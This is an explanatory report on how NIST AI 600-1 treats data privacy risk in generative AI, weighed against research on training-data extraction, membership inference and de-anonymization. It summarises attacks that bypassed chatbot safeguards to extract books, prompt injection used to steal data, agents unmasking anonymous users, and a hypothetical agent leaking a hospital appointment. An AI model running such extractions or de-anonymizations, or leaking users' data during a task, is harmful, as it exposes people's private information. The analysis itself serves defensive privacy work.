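# Data privacy as a generative AI risk in NIST AI 600-1

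## What is NIST AI 600-1, and what does it mean by data privacy risk?

NIST AI 600-1 is a voluntary US government guide to managing the risks of generative AI, which is AI that produces new text, images, audio or video resembling its training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce that develops measurements and technical standards, published it in July 2024. Its full title is *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, or "the profile" for short. The profile describes twelve risks, from easier access to chemical and biological weapons to the environmental impact of training models, and suggests actions that organizations can take against them. Data Privacy is the fourth risk on the list.

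### The framework behind the profile

The profile extends NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) and is hard to understand without it. Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST spent 18 months developing it and worked with more than 240 organizations from industry, academia, civil society and government, according to the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. Like the profile, the AI RMF is voluntary, and it applies to any sector and any use of AI. NIST is now revising it.

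The AI RMF sorts risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the culture of the organization. Map means working out what a system is for, whom it might affect and what could go wrong. Measure means testing and monitoring the risks identified in mapping, and Manage means deciding what to do about them and finding the staff and money to do it. Each function is divided into categories, and each category into subcategories, which are numbered outcomes. Under MEASURE 2.10, for instance, an organization has examined and documented the privacy risk of its system. Organizations decide for themselves how to achieve each outcome.

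Alongside the functions, NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be safe, valid and reliable, secure and resilient, explainable and interpretable, transparent and accountable, and fair, with harmful biases managed. The seventh characteristic, "privacy-enhanced", covers more than data security. It rests on norms that protect "human autonomy, identity, and dignity", including freedom from intrusion and a person's ability to consent to disclosure. NIST already warned in 2023 that AI systems can infer people's identities or previously private facts about them. It suggested privacy-enhancing technologies and removing identifying details as partial remedies, but noted that these can reduce accuracy when data is sparse. It asked organizations to resolve this trade-off openly and justify the result, but did not say how to resolve it.

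NIST also acknowledged that the guidance available at the time could not deal with generative AI or fully address membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The profile is meant to fill part of that gap.

A NIST profile applies the AI RMF to one setting or technology. The AI RMF's examples are a hiring profile and a fair housing profile. AI 600-1 is a cross-sectoral profile, so it covers a technology that hospitals, banks and schools might all use and has no rules specific to any of them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, required NIST to write it. The deadline was 270 days, according to the law firm Brownstein's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. NIST released the profile on the day of the deadline, July 26, 2024, according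 to another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*. The order did not make the profile binding on the organizations that use it.

### How the profile hangs on the AI RMF

The suggested actions come in tables, one for each subcategory that the profile covers. The action labelled MP-4.1-001 is the first one under MAP 4.1, and a tag beside it names the risk it addresses, in this case Data Privacy. An organization that already works through the AI RMF can therefore slot the new actions into its existing process. But NIST supplied actions for only some of the subcategories, as a count of the two documents shows:

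| Function | Subcategories in the AI RMF | Subcategories with actions in the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 19 | 15 |
| Map | 18 | 9 |
| Measure | 22 | 16 |
| Manage | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 72 | 49 |

That leaves 23 subcategories with nothing specific to generative AI. Coverage is thinnest in Map, where an organization is supposed to find its risks. NIST says that the AI RMF and its Playbook, an online collection of suggested steps for each outcome, already apply to generative AI, so the gap is less serious than it looks. But anyone who treats the profile as a complete checklist will miss a lot.

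The word "privacy" occurs in only two of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories, MEASURE 2.10 and MAP 1.6. The profile has actions for MEASURE 2.10 but none for MAP 1.6, which covers system requirements and for which NIST gives the example "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". The profile therefore offers no guidance specific to generative AI for the step where a design team would write privacy into the specification.

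NIST attributes the gaps to how it wrote the document. It drew on its Generative AI Public Working Group, an open online forum. The consultancy ML Strategies notes that the executive order also built on the group's efforts. NIST limited the group to four themes: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. Content provenance means tracing where digital content came from and who altered it, for example with watermarks. NIST says the suggested actions mainly address those four themes, and that it may add the missing subcategories later.

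Privacy was not one of the four primary considerations, though it comes up within them. NIST includes data protection, data retention and opt-outs in a list of governance tools, and notes that third-party systems can raise privacy risks. Its definition of an AI incident does not mention privacy, so a leaked medical record would have to qualify as a violation of rights or as psychological harm to count. Content provenance can even increase privacy risk, since the metadata may record who made something, when, and where they were. The advice on privacy is therefore mostly a by-product of work on other subjects, which does not mean that NIST thought privacy unimportant.

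### What counts as a data privacy risk

Under NIST's definition, Data Privacy covers the effects of "leakage and unauthorized use, disclosure, or de-anonymization" when the data is sensitive or counts as personally identifiable information (PII), which includes biometrics, health records and people's locations. De-anonymization means linking data without a name back to the person it concerns. NIST adds in a footnote that what counts as sensitive depends heavily on context, and gives political opinions, sex life and criminal convictions as examples of sensitive information.

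NIST added the word "use" to the definition after the draft version. The National Law Review's *Generative AI Poses Unique Risks to Data Security, NIST Warns* quotes the draft, which included leakage and "unauthorized disclosure or de-anonymization" but not unauthorized use. Under the final wording, a company that trains a model on personal data without permission can fall within the definition even if the model never repeats any of that data. The definition doesn't specify who must authorize the use, so it is unclear whether training counts as authorized when a website's terms of service permit it but the person who wrote the posts doesn't know about it.

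NIST explains the risk in section 2.4 of the profile, which is four paragraphs long. The first paragraph is about training. Generative models need large volumes of data, some of it personal, and NIST sees in this a risk to widely accepted privacy principles, including transparency, individual participation (which includes consent), and purpose specification. Purpose specification means that whoever collects personal data should say what it is for and use it only for that. For example, someone who put a résumé online in 2012 was looking for a job, and nobody could have asked them then about training a language model. NIST doesn't say that such training violates the principles, or when consent would be necessary.

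NIST next claims that most developers do not disclose the specific sources of their training data, so users cannot easily tell whether the data included PII or how it was collected. NIST's phrase "user awareness" is a bit narrow, because the people in the data may not be users. Earlier in the profile, NIST also notes that outsiders struggle to estimate how large the risks are when they cannot see the training data.

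NIST also notes that language models under attack have revealed sensitive information from their training data. It calls this problem data memorization and warns that it can affect even data that appears in only a few training samples. Memorization is the storing of particular examples in the model, and extraction is getting the model to output them. A model can store a phone number without anyone ever extracting it. NIST adds that the information revealed in these attacks came "from the public domain". Repeating public information can still harm people, because a phone number that a model gives out on request exposes its owner more than the same number on a forgotten web page, but NIST doesn't spell out that argument.

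Attribute inference is different from leakage. A model may correctly deduce personal facts that were neither in its training data nor disclosed by the user, which NIST describes as "stitching together information from disparate sources". Removing a person's record from the training data helps prevent leakage, but it does much less to stop a model from deducing where the person lives from clues in their writing.

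NIST then says that an inference can hurt someone even when it is wrong, especially when it touches something the person considers sensitive or when others use it against them. That seems right, since an employer who reads a false statement that an applicant has a criminal conviction may act on it just as if it were true. But a false statement doesn't disclose or leak anything, so Section 2.4 covers more than the definition it is supposed to explain. An organization that works from the one-line definition could reasonably conclude that made-up claims about people belong only under Confabulation, NIST's term for false content that a model presents with confidence.

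According to the last paragraph, exposing personal information can lead directly to extortion or an affront to someone's dignity. Predictions that a model makes from PII or from protected attributes, such as race, can also contribute to adverse decisions. NIST distinguishes allocative harms, such as losing a loan or a job, from representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a group, and refers the reader to the risk it calls Harmful Bias and Homogenization.

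Section 2.4 qualifies nearly all of these claims with "may" or "can". NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, but the section estimates neither for any of the harms it lists. NIST limited the profile to risks with some empirical evidence behind them, so the section is not speculation, but it does not rank the harms.

NIST's list of privacy risks is also incomplete. Section 2.4 links to a taxonomy by Lee, Yang and colleagues, who identify twelve privacy risks that AI creates or makes worse. NIST's text covers several of them, including unwanted disclosure and the secondary use of data. Two that it does not cover are surveillance, which AI can intensify because it needs so much data, and physiognomy, the practice of guessing at someone's character from their appearance. NIST may have left these out because they are less obviously related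 to chatbots, though it is easy to imagine image models being used for physiognomy.

### Where Data Privacy meets the other risks

In a footnote to its list of twelve risks, NIST offers one possible way of grouping them, derived in part from the UK's International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. The groups are technical risks, where the model malfunctions; misuse by people; and ecosystem or societal risks. Data Privacy is the only risk that appears in all three groups, while the other eleven appear in one each. NIST doesn't explain why, but privacy problems can fit all three groups: a model can output a memorized address unprompted, an attacker can deliberately extract it, and the mass collection of personal data for training affects people who have never used the system. No single team can handle all of these problems. Engineers can work on the first and security staff on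 the second, but no single organization can fully control the third.

Privacy is also relevant to other risks on the list. NIST attaches the characteristic "privacy-enhanced" to six of the twelve.

Among the profile's other risks, Information Security is the closest to Data Privacy. NIST places the confidentiality of training data there, along with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a model's input and can use them to steal data. Roughly, an intruder copying the training set is a security failure and the model reciting it is a privacy failure, though the difference won't matter to the person whose records get out. OWASP's *AI Privacy*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, makes a more useful distinction between protecting personal data and the further rights that people have over it, such as consent, limits on use, correction and erasure. Good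 security can provide the protection but not the rights, since a company may perfectly guard data that it should never have collected. The profile deals with those rights mostly under Data Privacy, where section 2.4 covers consent and purpose but does not mention correction or erasure.

The Data Privacy and Intellectual Property risks overlap when models memorize training data. If a model reproduces a copyrighted work from its training data, NIST treats this as a possible infringement and refers back to Data Privacy to explain how it happens. NIST also puts the unauthorized use or imitation of a person's identity, likeness or voice under Intellectual Property. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary mistakenly lists this under Data Privacy. The error is understandable, and NIST itself is inconsistent, since it counts facial likenesses as personally identifiable information in one of its suggested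 actions.

The profile covers intimate deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, under a separate risk called Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content. NIST says this material can cause privacy, psychological, and even physical harms, and that training data may unintentionally include real intimate images that the people in them never agreed to share. A footnote in the profile gives sex life as an example of sensitive information, so those images count as sensitive personal data. The main action on intimate deepfakes is a policy to prevent systems from generating them, but NIST did not give it the Data Privacy tag, so a privacy officer who searches only for that tag will miss it.

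## How do generative models expose personal data, and how strong is the evidence?

### Memorization and extraction

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model could reproduce some of its training text word for word. Training adjusts a model to give a high probability to the text that came next in its training data, and a model that had memorized all of the data would do this perfectly. On average, real models predict their training text hardly any better than other text. Many researchers used to take this as a sign that models would not leak their training data, because the average concealed the exceptions.

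"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", the older of two studies that the profile cites on memorization, tested GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. The researchers generated 600,000 samples, ranked them by signs of memorization and picked 1,800 to check. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 contained training text. Most of these were material such as news stories, error logs and software licenses, but 46 named individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private people. GPT-2 also combined real details into false statements. One sample described a real murder but blamed it on someone who had died in an unrelated shooting.

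NIST's warning that memorization can affect data found in only a few training samples is correct, but a single sample can contain the same string many times. Carlini and colleagues counted a whole web page as one sample, and the random strings they list as coming from a single page occurred at least 10 times on it. In a separate test with web links, GPT-2 reproduced every link that occurred 33 times or more, but none of the listed links that occurred 17 times or fewer. So a phone number that appears once on one page was probably safer from GPT-2 than NIST's warning suggests.

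The second study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), measured what increases memorization. It tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from their training set, an 825-gigabyte public collection called the Pile. The researchers gave each model the start of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Repetition in the training data and longer prompts also raised it. The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

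These percentages don't describe the Pile as a whole, because the sample deliberately overrepresented repeated text. The largest model memorized an estimated 1% or more of the full dataset. An attacker also rarely has the 450 tokens that come before the secret. However, most of the successes were not lucky guesses. GPT-2, which served as a control because it had a different training set, completed only about 6% of the same passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

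In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 real email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers from the Pile and gave models the text that preceded each one. A model with 6.9 billion parameters reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and one with 160 million parameters reproduced 2.7%. The larger model reproduced almost 20% of the email addresses but only 3 to 5% of the phone numbers.

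*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests like this overstate memorization because the prompt often contains strong clues to the answer. For example, anyone who knows a person's name and employer can guess their work email address. The researchers tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, and the largest completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. Nearly all the successes came from prompts that already contained most of the answer, such as a fax number one digit away from the phone number. Without such clues, the success rate fell to almost zero.

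Some of the email addresses that Subramani and colleagues counted were probably guesses. That is a serious objection, but a correct guess still gives a stranger a working address. Models also leak addresses when prompts name nobody. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes 5,000 such prompts to the model GPT-J-6B, and the replies contained on average 374 distinct addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. Enron's staff wrote to each other often, so this is a favorable case for extraction.

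All of these models are old or small. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on commercial chatbots. In 2025, the researchers tried to recover copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. In most experiments they recovered 10% of a book or less. In the worst case, Claude produced 95.8% of a Harry Potter novel almost verbatim after they bypassed its safeguards. Gemini and Grok produced more than 70% of the same book without a bypass. The companies' safeguards therefore did not reliably stop the models from reproducing memorized text. But famous books appear online far more often than most people's home addresses, so these results are little help in estimating how often a chatbot reveals an address.

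According to *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), chat models seldom emit training text under the standard tests, but further training on new data (fine-tuning) can make them emit it again. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared in the data was a poor predictor of whether the model memorized it. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records therefore can't assume that the model won't memorize details about customers who rarely appear in them.

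Ordinary users see much less copied training text than attackers do. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared ordinary prompts with attacks on three fully open models, including the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, and searched the complete training data for matches. At most 0.03% of outputs were long, exact copies of training text when the prompts were everyday sentences, compared with 0.14 to 0.52% when the attack prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, or a single common word, the models often copied as much as they did under attack, though most of that text was licenses, code and templates.

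### Working out whose data is in a model

Membership inference is harder than extraction results suggest. The strongest attacks compare a model's confidence in a document with the confidence of reference models whose training data is known. Researchers score these attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack ranks a random training document above a random document from outside the training set, so guessing scores 0.5. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to make the attack as strong as they could, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions.

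Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated an official training stage of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo 2, swapping in one document, chosen by coin flip, from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared the result with the released model, whose training differed only in those swaps. Even with this ideal reference, which no real attacker would have, AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of documents outside the training data, the basic attack caught only 3.8% of those in it. If one in a hundred candidate documents were in the training data, about 96% of the documents flagged at that threshold would be false positives. Using separate thresholds for each type of document and a refined score raised the catch rate to 31.4%.

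Training data is much easier to detect in groups of documents than in single ones. With thirteen matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been part of training. Repetition also helped, and the attack caught most papers that had appeared between four and eight times. A clinic's whole archive may therefore be detectable even though a single medical letter is fairly well hidden. The difficulty of detecting single documents also means that people who suspect a developer used their writing will rarely be able to prove it from the model alone.

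### Inference and de-anonymization

The evidence is stronger for attribute inference. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 520 Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes from the comments: age, education, sex, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers estimate that the models did this at a hundredth of the cost of human labelers and 240 times faster. However, the "right" answers were the researchers' own judgments from reading the profiles, so the study measures how well a model matches a careful human investigator, and a model that does this well is still a privacy risk.

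Removing names does not solve the problem, because other details can still give clues. A commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" is probably in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver. After Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed places, names, organizations, dates and ages, GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%. Deleting memorized text wouldn't help either, since the model can make these inferences about people it has never encountered before. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) argues that differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect a result, also can't fully prevent inferences from what people type.

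An AI agent can work out who someone is, not just details such as her age, job and city. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the identifying details and gave the resulting profiles to an AI agent with web search. It correctly identified 226 of the users, or 67%, and 90% of the guesses it made were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

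They then tested the matching at scale, searching for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Recall is the share of people whom the method correctly finds, and precision is the share of its guesses that are correct:

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older technique, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings | 0.1% | 0.1% |
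| Search by similarity of AI-written profiles | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| The same search, with a reasoning model checking the candidates | 54.2% | 45.1% |

These people were easier to identify than most, since someone who links a LinkedIn page to an account isn't trying to hide. Every search also had a correct match to find. In a harder test, which matched Reddit users between film forums using only their opinions about films, recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. The method worked better on people who had discussed more films. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

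The most realistic test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had partly redacted before publishing. From 33 transcripts, the agent named 11 people, and Lermen and colleagues judged nine of the names correct, though they could not fully verify them. The sample is small, but these were real people whose identities the redactions were meant to protect. NIST included de-anonymization in its definition of the risk without explaining how it might happen, and de-anonymization is now one of the best-supported parts of that definition.

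Agents may do more than find a person's name. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes agents that gather and combine a person's public traces from different platforms, and reports that people felt violated and helpless when they learned about it. Each trace may be harmless by itself, so a rule that protects only private information doesn't address the problem.

### Faces, voices and photographs

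NIST's definition lists biometric data first, but section 2.4 doesn't explain how a model might expose a face or a voice. The rates above all come from text, so they don't show this either. Carlini and colleagues mention an older attack that can recover a blurry image of a particular person from a face recognition model, but such a model classifies faces rather than generating them.

Inference from images is closer to the profile's subject. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* cites research in which language models inferred sensitive attributes from pictures as well as text. A street sign or shop front in the background of a photograph could reveal a location much as the hook turn did, but the 86% location accuracy that Staab's team measured does not apply to photographs. Voices can also contain clues about the speaker. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!* (Lee et al., 2023)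 cites a 2018 BBC report about an Amazon patent on "voice-sniffing" algorithms, but a patent shows that a company had an idea, which is weaker evidence than a working product.

The biometric part of the definition therefore has less support than the rest. It still deserves attention because people can't change their face the way they can change a leaked phone number.

### Use without permission

Personal data certainly gets into training sets. Subramani and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses and 278,000 US and Canadian phone numbers in the standard format. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found many birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, another widely used collection of web text. These findings don't show whether anyone authorized the data's inclusion, which is harder to determine.

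Conversations with chatbots are more sensitive than most web pages because people write them for a much smaller audience. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a survey of 422 people about how often they share ten kinds of personal data with AI systems, from religion to criminal records. Respondents who ran a model on their own computer reported sharing most kinds more often, which suggests that the others hold back when a company can read their messages. GovTech Singapore's *Identifying Privacy Risks*, a government guide, warns that applications that log every conversation build up large stores of intimate information that staff can misuse and intruders can steal. If a developer also trains a model on those logs, the model may memorize private messages.

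Companies can also use chats for advertising. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) cites an October 2025 news report that Meta planned to sell targeted advertising based on what people told its AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash wants medical information, so using the question to target ads would be an example of the purpose problem that NIST describes. ChatGPT's memory feature, which keeps facts about a user between conversations, has a stricter stated policy. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), it may not store sensitive details such as religion or health unless the user explicitly asks. Such rules are useful, but the re-identified interviews show how much a conversation can reveal even after someone has removed the obvious details.

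Lee and colleagues separate the privacy harms that AI creates from those it worsens, using a taxonomy built from 321 incidents. *Shaping the future*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the incidents as fact-checked and dating from 2013 to 2023. In the taxonomy, AI creates new forms of identification, distortion (false but believable material about a person), unwanted disclosure and physiognomy. It worsens surveillance and the secondary use of data, which companies practiced long before language models. A model that recites someone's address therefore falls among the new harms, while training on old web posts repeats an existing abuse at a larger scale. The incidents can't be used to estimate how common each harm is, because a database of reported cases leaves out whatever nobody noticed, and most of the period came before chatbots were popular.

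### Agents

An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by reading email or making bookings. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for dinner. It finds a hospital appointment in their calendar and passes this on to the restaurant's software as the reason for a late arrival. The user may see only a message that the table is booked. This leak doesn't involve extracting training data, and a test of the model's visible answers would miss it.

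MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a draft taxonomy of the privacy risks posed by AI agents on October 1, 2026. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that the draft sorts 25 risks into five domains and adds a six-stage method for tracing an incident from its trigger to the harm. The taxonomy builds partly on NIST's AI RMF and covers what an agent collects, keeps, passes on and does. The consortium describes this as a move "from what a model knows to what it does". The draft is useful for identifying risks, but tests that could show how often agents fail in these ways are not due until 2027.

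The researcher Niloofar Mireshghallah goes further in her talk *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, arguing that privacy for agents is no longer about memorized training data at all. That seems too strong, since agents run on language models that still memorize. But she is right that access matters more than it did. GovTech Singapore's guide lists excessive permissions as a separate privacy risk, and prompt injection, which the profile warns about, is more serious when the attacked system can open a person's inbox.

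On November 9, 2026, NIST released a draft update to its account of these attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), by Apostol Vassilev of NIST and four coauthors, with comments open until December 18. The draft classifies attacks on AI systems by the stage of development at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways to limit the damage. This should help with the stolen inbox, but it applies less well to the restaurant booking, which involved no attack.

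## What does the profile tell organizations to do, and would it work?

The profile contains 212 suggested actions, and NIST tagged 29 of them Data Privacy:

| Function | Suggested actions | Tagged Data Privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 9 |
| Map | 39 | 9 |
| Measure | 72 | 7 |
| Manage | 43 | 4 |
| Total | 212 | 29 |

Only four of the 29 suggested actions tagged for data privacy are in Manage, the function where organizations act on risks. All but two of the 29 are also tagged for other risks. The two exceptions, MP-4.1-001 and MP-4.1-009, both involve looking for personal data in a model's output.

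### What the actions involve

Most of the tagged actions call for policies, records and checks. GV-1.1-001 is to align the use of generative AI with the law, including privacy law, which organizations are already required to do. GV-6.1-009 adds privacy to the checks organizations run before buying from an AI supplier, and extends those checks to products with generative AI built in. The extension is useful because a bank, for example, may not notice that an update has added a chatbot to its scheduling software.

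Three actions deal with training data. GV-1.2-001 calls for policies on documenting where the data came from, MP-4.1-004 for a record of how the organization selects and prepares it, and MP-4.1-010 for a check that any use of sensitive data is legal. These actions could reduce the secrecy about sources that NIST criticizes in section 2.4, but a developer can follow the first two without telling the public anything. NIST weakened both by allowing for "the proprietary nature of training approaches" in GV-1.2-001 and applying MP-4.1-004 only "to the extent possible".

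Action MP-4.1-005 calls for policies on collecting and keeping data, and lists leaks of personal information, "including facial likenesses of individuals", among the risks to consider. No other tagged action mentions faces. NIST doesn't suggest how long to keep data.

Under MP-4.1-001, an organization periodically checks generated content for privacy risks, and under MP-4.1-009 it uses tools to detect personal data in text, images, video or audio. Both steps are sensible, but a detector that looks for names and phone numbers won't flag a model's correct inference of someone's income from her comments.

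MS-2.2-003 lets people revoke their consent to the present or future use of their data, and MS-2.2-004 recommends anonymization, differential privacy or similar techniques. NIST put both under MEASURE 2.2, which covers evaluations involving human subjects, so they protect people who take part in a study of the system. People whose old web posts ended up in a training set never enrolled in a study, so the right to withdraw may not apply to them. NIST recommends differential privacy only to stop others from linking AI-generated content back to those subjects, and no action recommends it for training a model.

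Under the Manage function, MG-2.2-009 suggests that organizations consider synthetic data, which is artificial data with the same statistical properties as real records. MG-4.3-003 tells them to report incidents where the law requires it, and gives breach reporting under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, as an example.

### Privacy actions without the privacy tag

MEASURE 2.10 is the AI RMF's subcategory on privacy risk, yet none of its three actions in the profile has the Data Privacy tag. The most important of them, MS-2.10-001, is also the best privacy test in the profile. It tells organizations to red-team the system, which means attacking it on purpose to find its weaknesses. Testers check whether the system outputs training data, reveals biometric or personal information, or discloses people's locations. They also look at membership inference, which is working out whether a particular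 record was in the training data. NIST tagged this action Human-AI Configuration, Information Integrity and Intellectual Property.

MS-2.10-003, on removing duplicates from training data, is tagged only Harmful Bias and Homogenization, although duplicates also make memorization more likely. Under MS-2.10-002, organizations should ask users what they expect from content provenance. That is an odd choice for a privacy subcategory, and it is probably there because NIST had limited its working group to four themes.

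Other relevant actions also lack the tag. GV-6.2-007 covers reviewing contracts for terms that could help vendors collect data without authorization or reuse it for their own purposes, and part of GV-1.7-002 concerns data leaks after an organization retires a system. MS-1.3-003, under which a system's developers should not run the feedback exercises on it, has the Data Privacy tag for no obvious reason. Another action is tagged "Civil Rights violations", which isn't one of the twelve risks. The most likely explanation is hasty editing. Anyone who filters the actions by tag will miss the main test for leaked training data, so it is safer to read all 212.

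### An example: a hospital group

Suppose a US hospital group wants AI to draft replies to patients' messages to their doctors. The group licenses a language model from a supplier and fine-tunes it on several years of these messages.

Under Govern, the group's lawyers check the plan against HIPAA and other privacy law (GV-1.1-001), and its procurement staff vet the supplier (GV-6.1-009). The group lists the system in an inventory, with a note about the sensitive data involved (GV-1.6-003), and plans for incidents in the supplier's technology (GV-6.2-003). The contract should stop the supplier from training its other products on patients' messages, but the relevant action, GV-6.2-007, isn't tagged for data privacy. NIST also doesn't assign responsibility for each action. Each table of actions ends with a list of tasks, such as "Procurement" or "AI Deployment", but not every task applies to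 every action, so organizations have to work out which actions are theirs. The hospital and the supplier could easily each assume that the other had searched the original training data for medical records.

In Map, the group considers what the tool is for and what data it will use (MP-1.1-001). It reassesses the risks because it is moving a general model into medicine (MP-4.1-008), and it decides how long to keep the messages (MP-4.1-005). NIST tells the group to check that the use is legal, but doesn't say whether patients should have to agree before the group trains a model on their messages to doctors. It gives no further guidance to a group that wants to do more than the law requires.

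Checking the output for personal data (MP-4.1-009) is also harder than it sounds. The tool is working properly when it gives Mrs. Jones the date of her own scan, but sending the same sentence to another patient is a breach. A detector that only recognizes personal data can't tell these cases apart, so the group also needs to check who is receiving the message.

Under the Measure function, the group would red-team the model (MS-2.10-001). NIST doesn't specify how many prompts to try, whether the testers should have direct access to the model's parameters, or how many leaks are too many. GV-1.3-002, which calls for minimum thresholds before a "go" or "no-go" decision, has no Data Privacy tag. Thresholds matter because a low leak rate can still do a lot of damage. If one draft in 10,000 revealed another patient's details, a group that handled 100,000 messages a week would have about ten leaks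 a week. The testers should also check for leaks about patients who wrote only once, since fine-tuned models can memorize rare details too.

Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, argues that a company can complete a privacy checklist and still approve a system that leaks. In a survey by VentureBeat, which published the article, 42% of respondents who test AI before release said their tests had missed failures, and about half of those failures reached customers. The survey covered failures of every kind, so it doesn't show how often privacy tests fail.

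Kota instead proposes testing for specific failures. For example, testers put a harmless instruction in a public document and an invented secret in a private one, then ask the assistant a question likely to retrieve both. The system fails if the secret turns up in an answer, a link or a call to another tool. To check an opt-out, testers create similar records just before and just after a user opts out and trace where each one goes, because a confirmation message doesn't show that the system honored the choice. To check an agent, they give it a task in one folder, plant fake records in neighboring folders and see whether it asks permission before looking there. The hospital could adapt the first test by adding messages from invented patients to the training data and trying to extract them. These tests have clear pass or fail criteria, which most of the profile's actions lack.

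If the tool leaks a diagnosis, the group moves to Manage and reports the breach (MG-4.3-003). Its notes on how it fine-tuned the model (MG-3.2-002) should help it find the cause. NIST recommends having criteria for switching a system off (MG-2.4-004), but the group has to write them. The profile also leaves unclear what the group should do about a message the model has memorized but nobody has extracted, or about a patient who asks it to delete her messages. MG-4.1-006 mentions tracking deletions and corrections, but its purpose is to keep the origins of content verifiable, and it doesn't cover what the trained model has already learned.

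### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only technical remedy in the profile that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset with one record added or removed, and S any set of possible results. M is differentially private if, for all such D, D′ and S,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

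The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a small allowance added to that limit. Suppose that training without Mrs. Jones's record has a 1% probability of producing a model that names her diagnosis in response to a certain prompt. If ε is 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so including her record can raise the probability to at most about 7.4%, plus δ. If ε is 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the limit rises to almost 100%, so the formula alone guarantees her very little protection. This is a worst case, and real attacks may be much less successful.

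Developers usually do this by changing how the model learns. In ordinary training, each example shifts the model's parameters toward values that predict it better. In private training, the developer limits the size of each example's shift and adds random noise to the total. This helps privacy because no single example can leave a clear trace, but it also makes it hard for the model to learn a fact that appears only a few times.

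NIST covers the method in a separate publication, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In the December 2023 draft, Near and Darais advised readers to use existing software libraries because mistakes are easy to make. They also warned that a breach of the raw data nullifies the guarantee, so the hospital would still have to secure its message archive. The noise can also make results less fair. NIST noted in slides about the draft that it affects small groups more. Patients who write in a less common language might therefore get worse replies.

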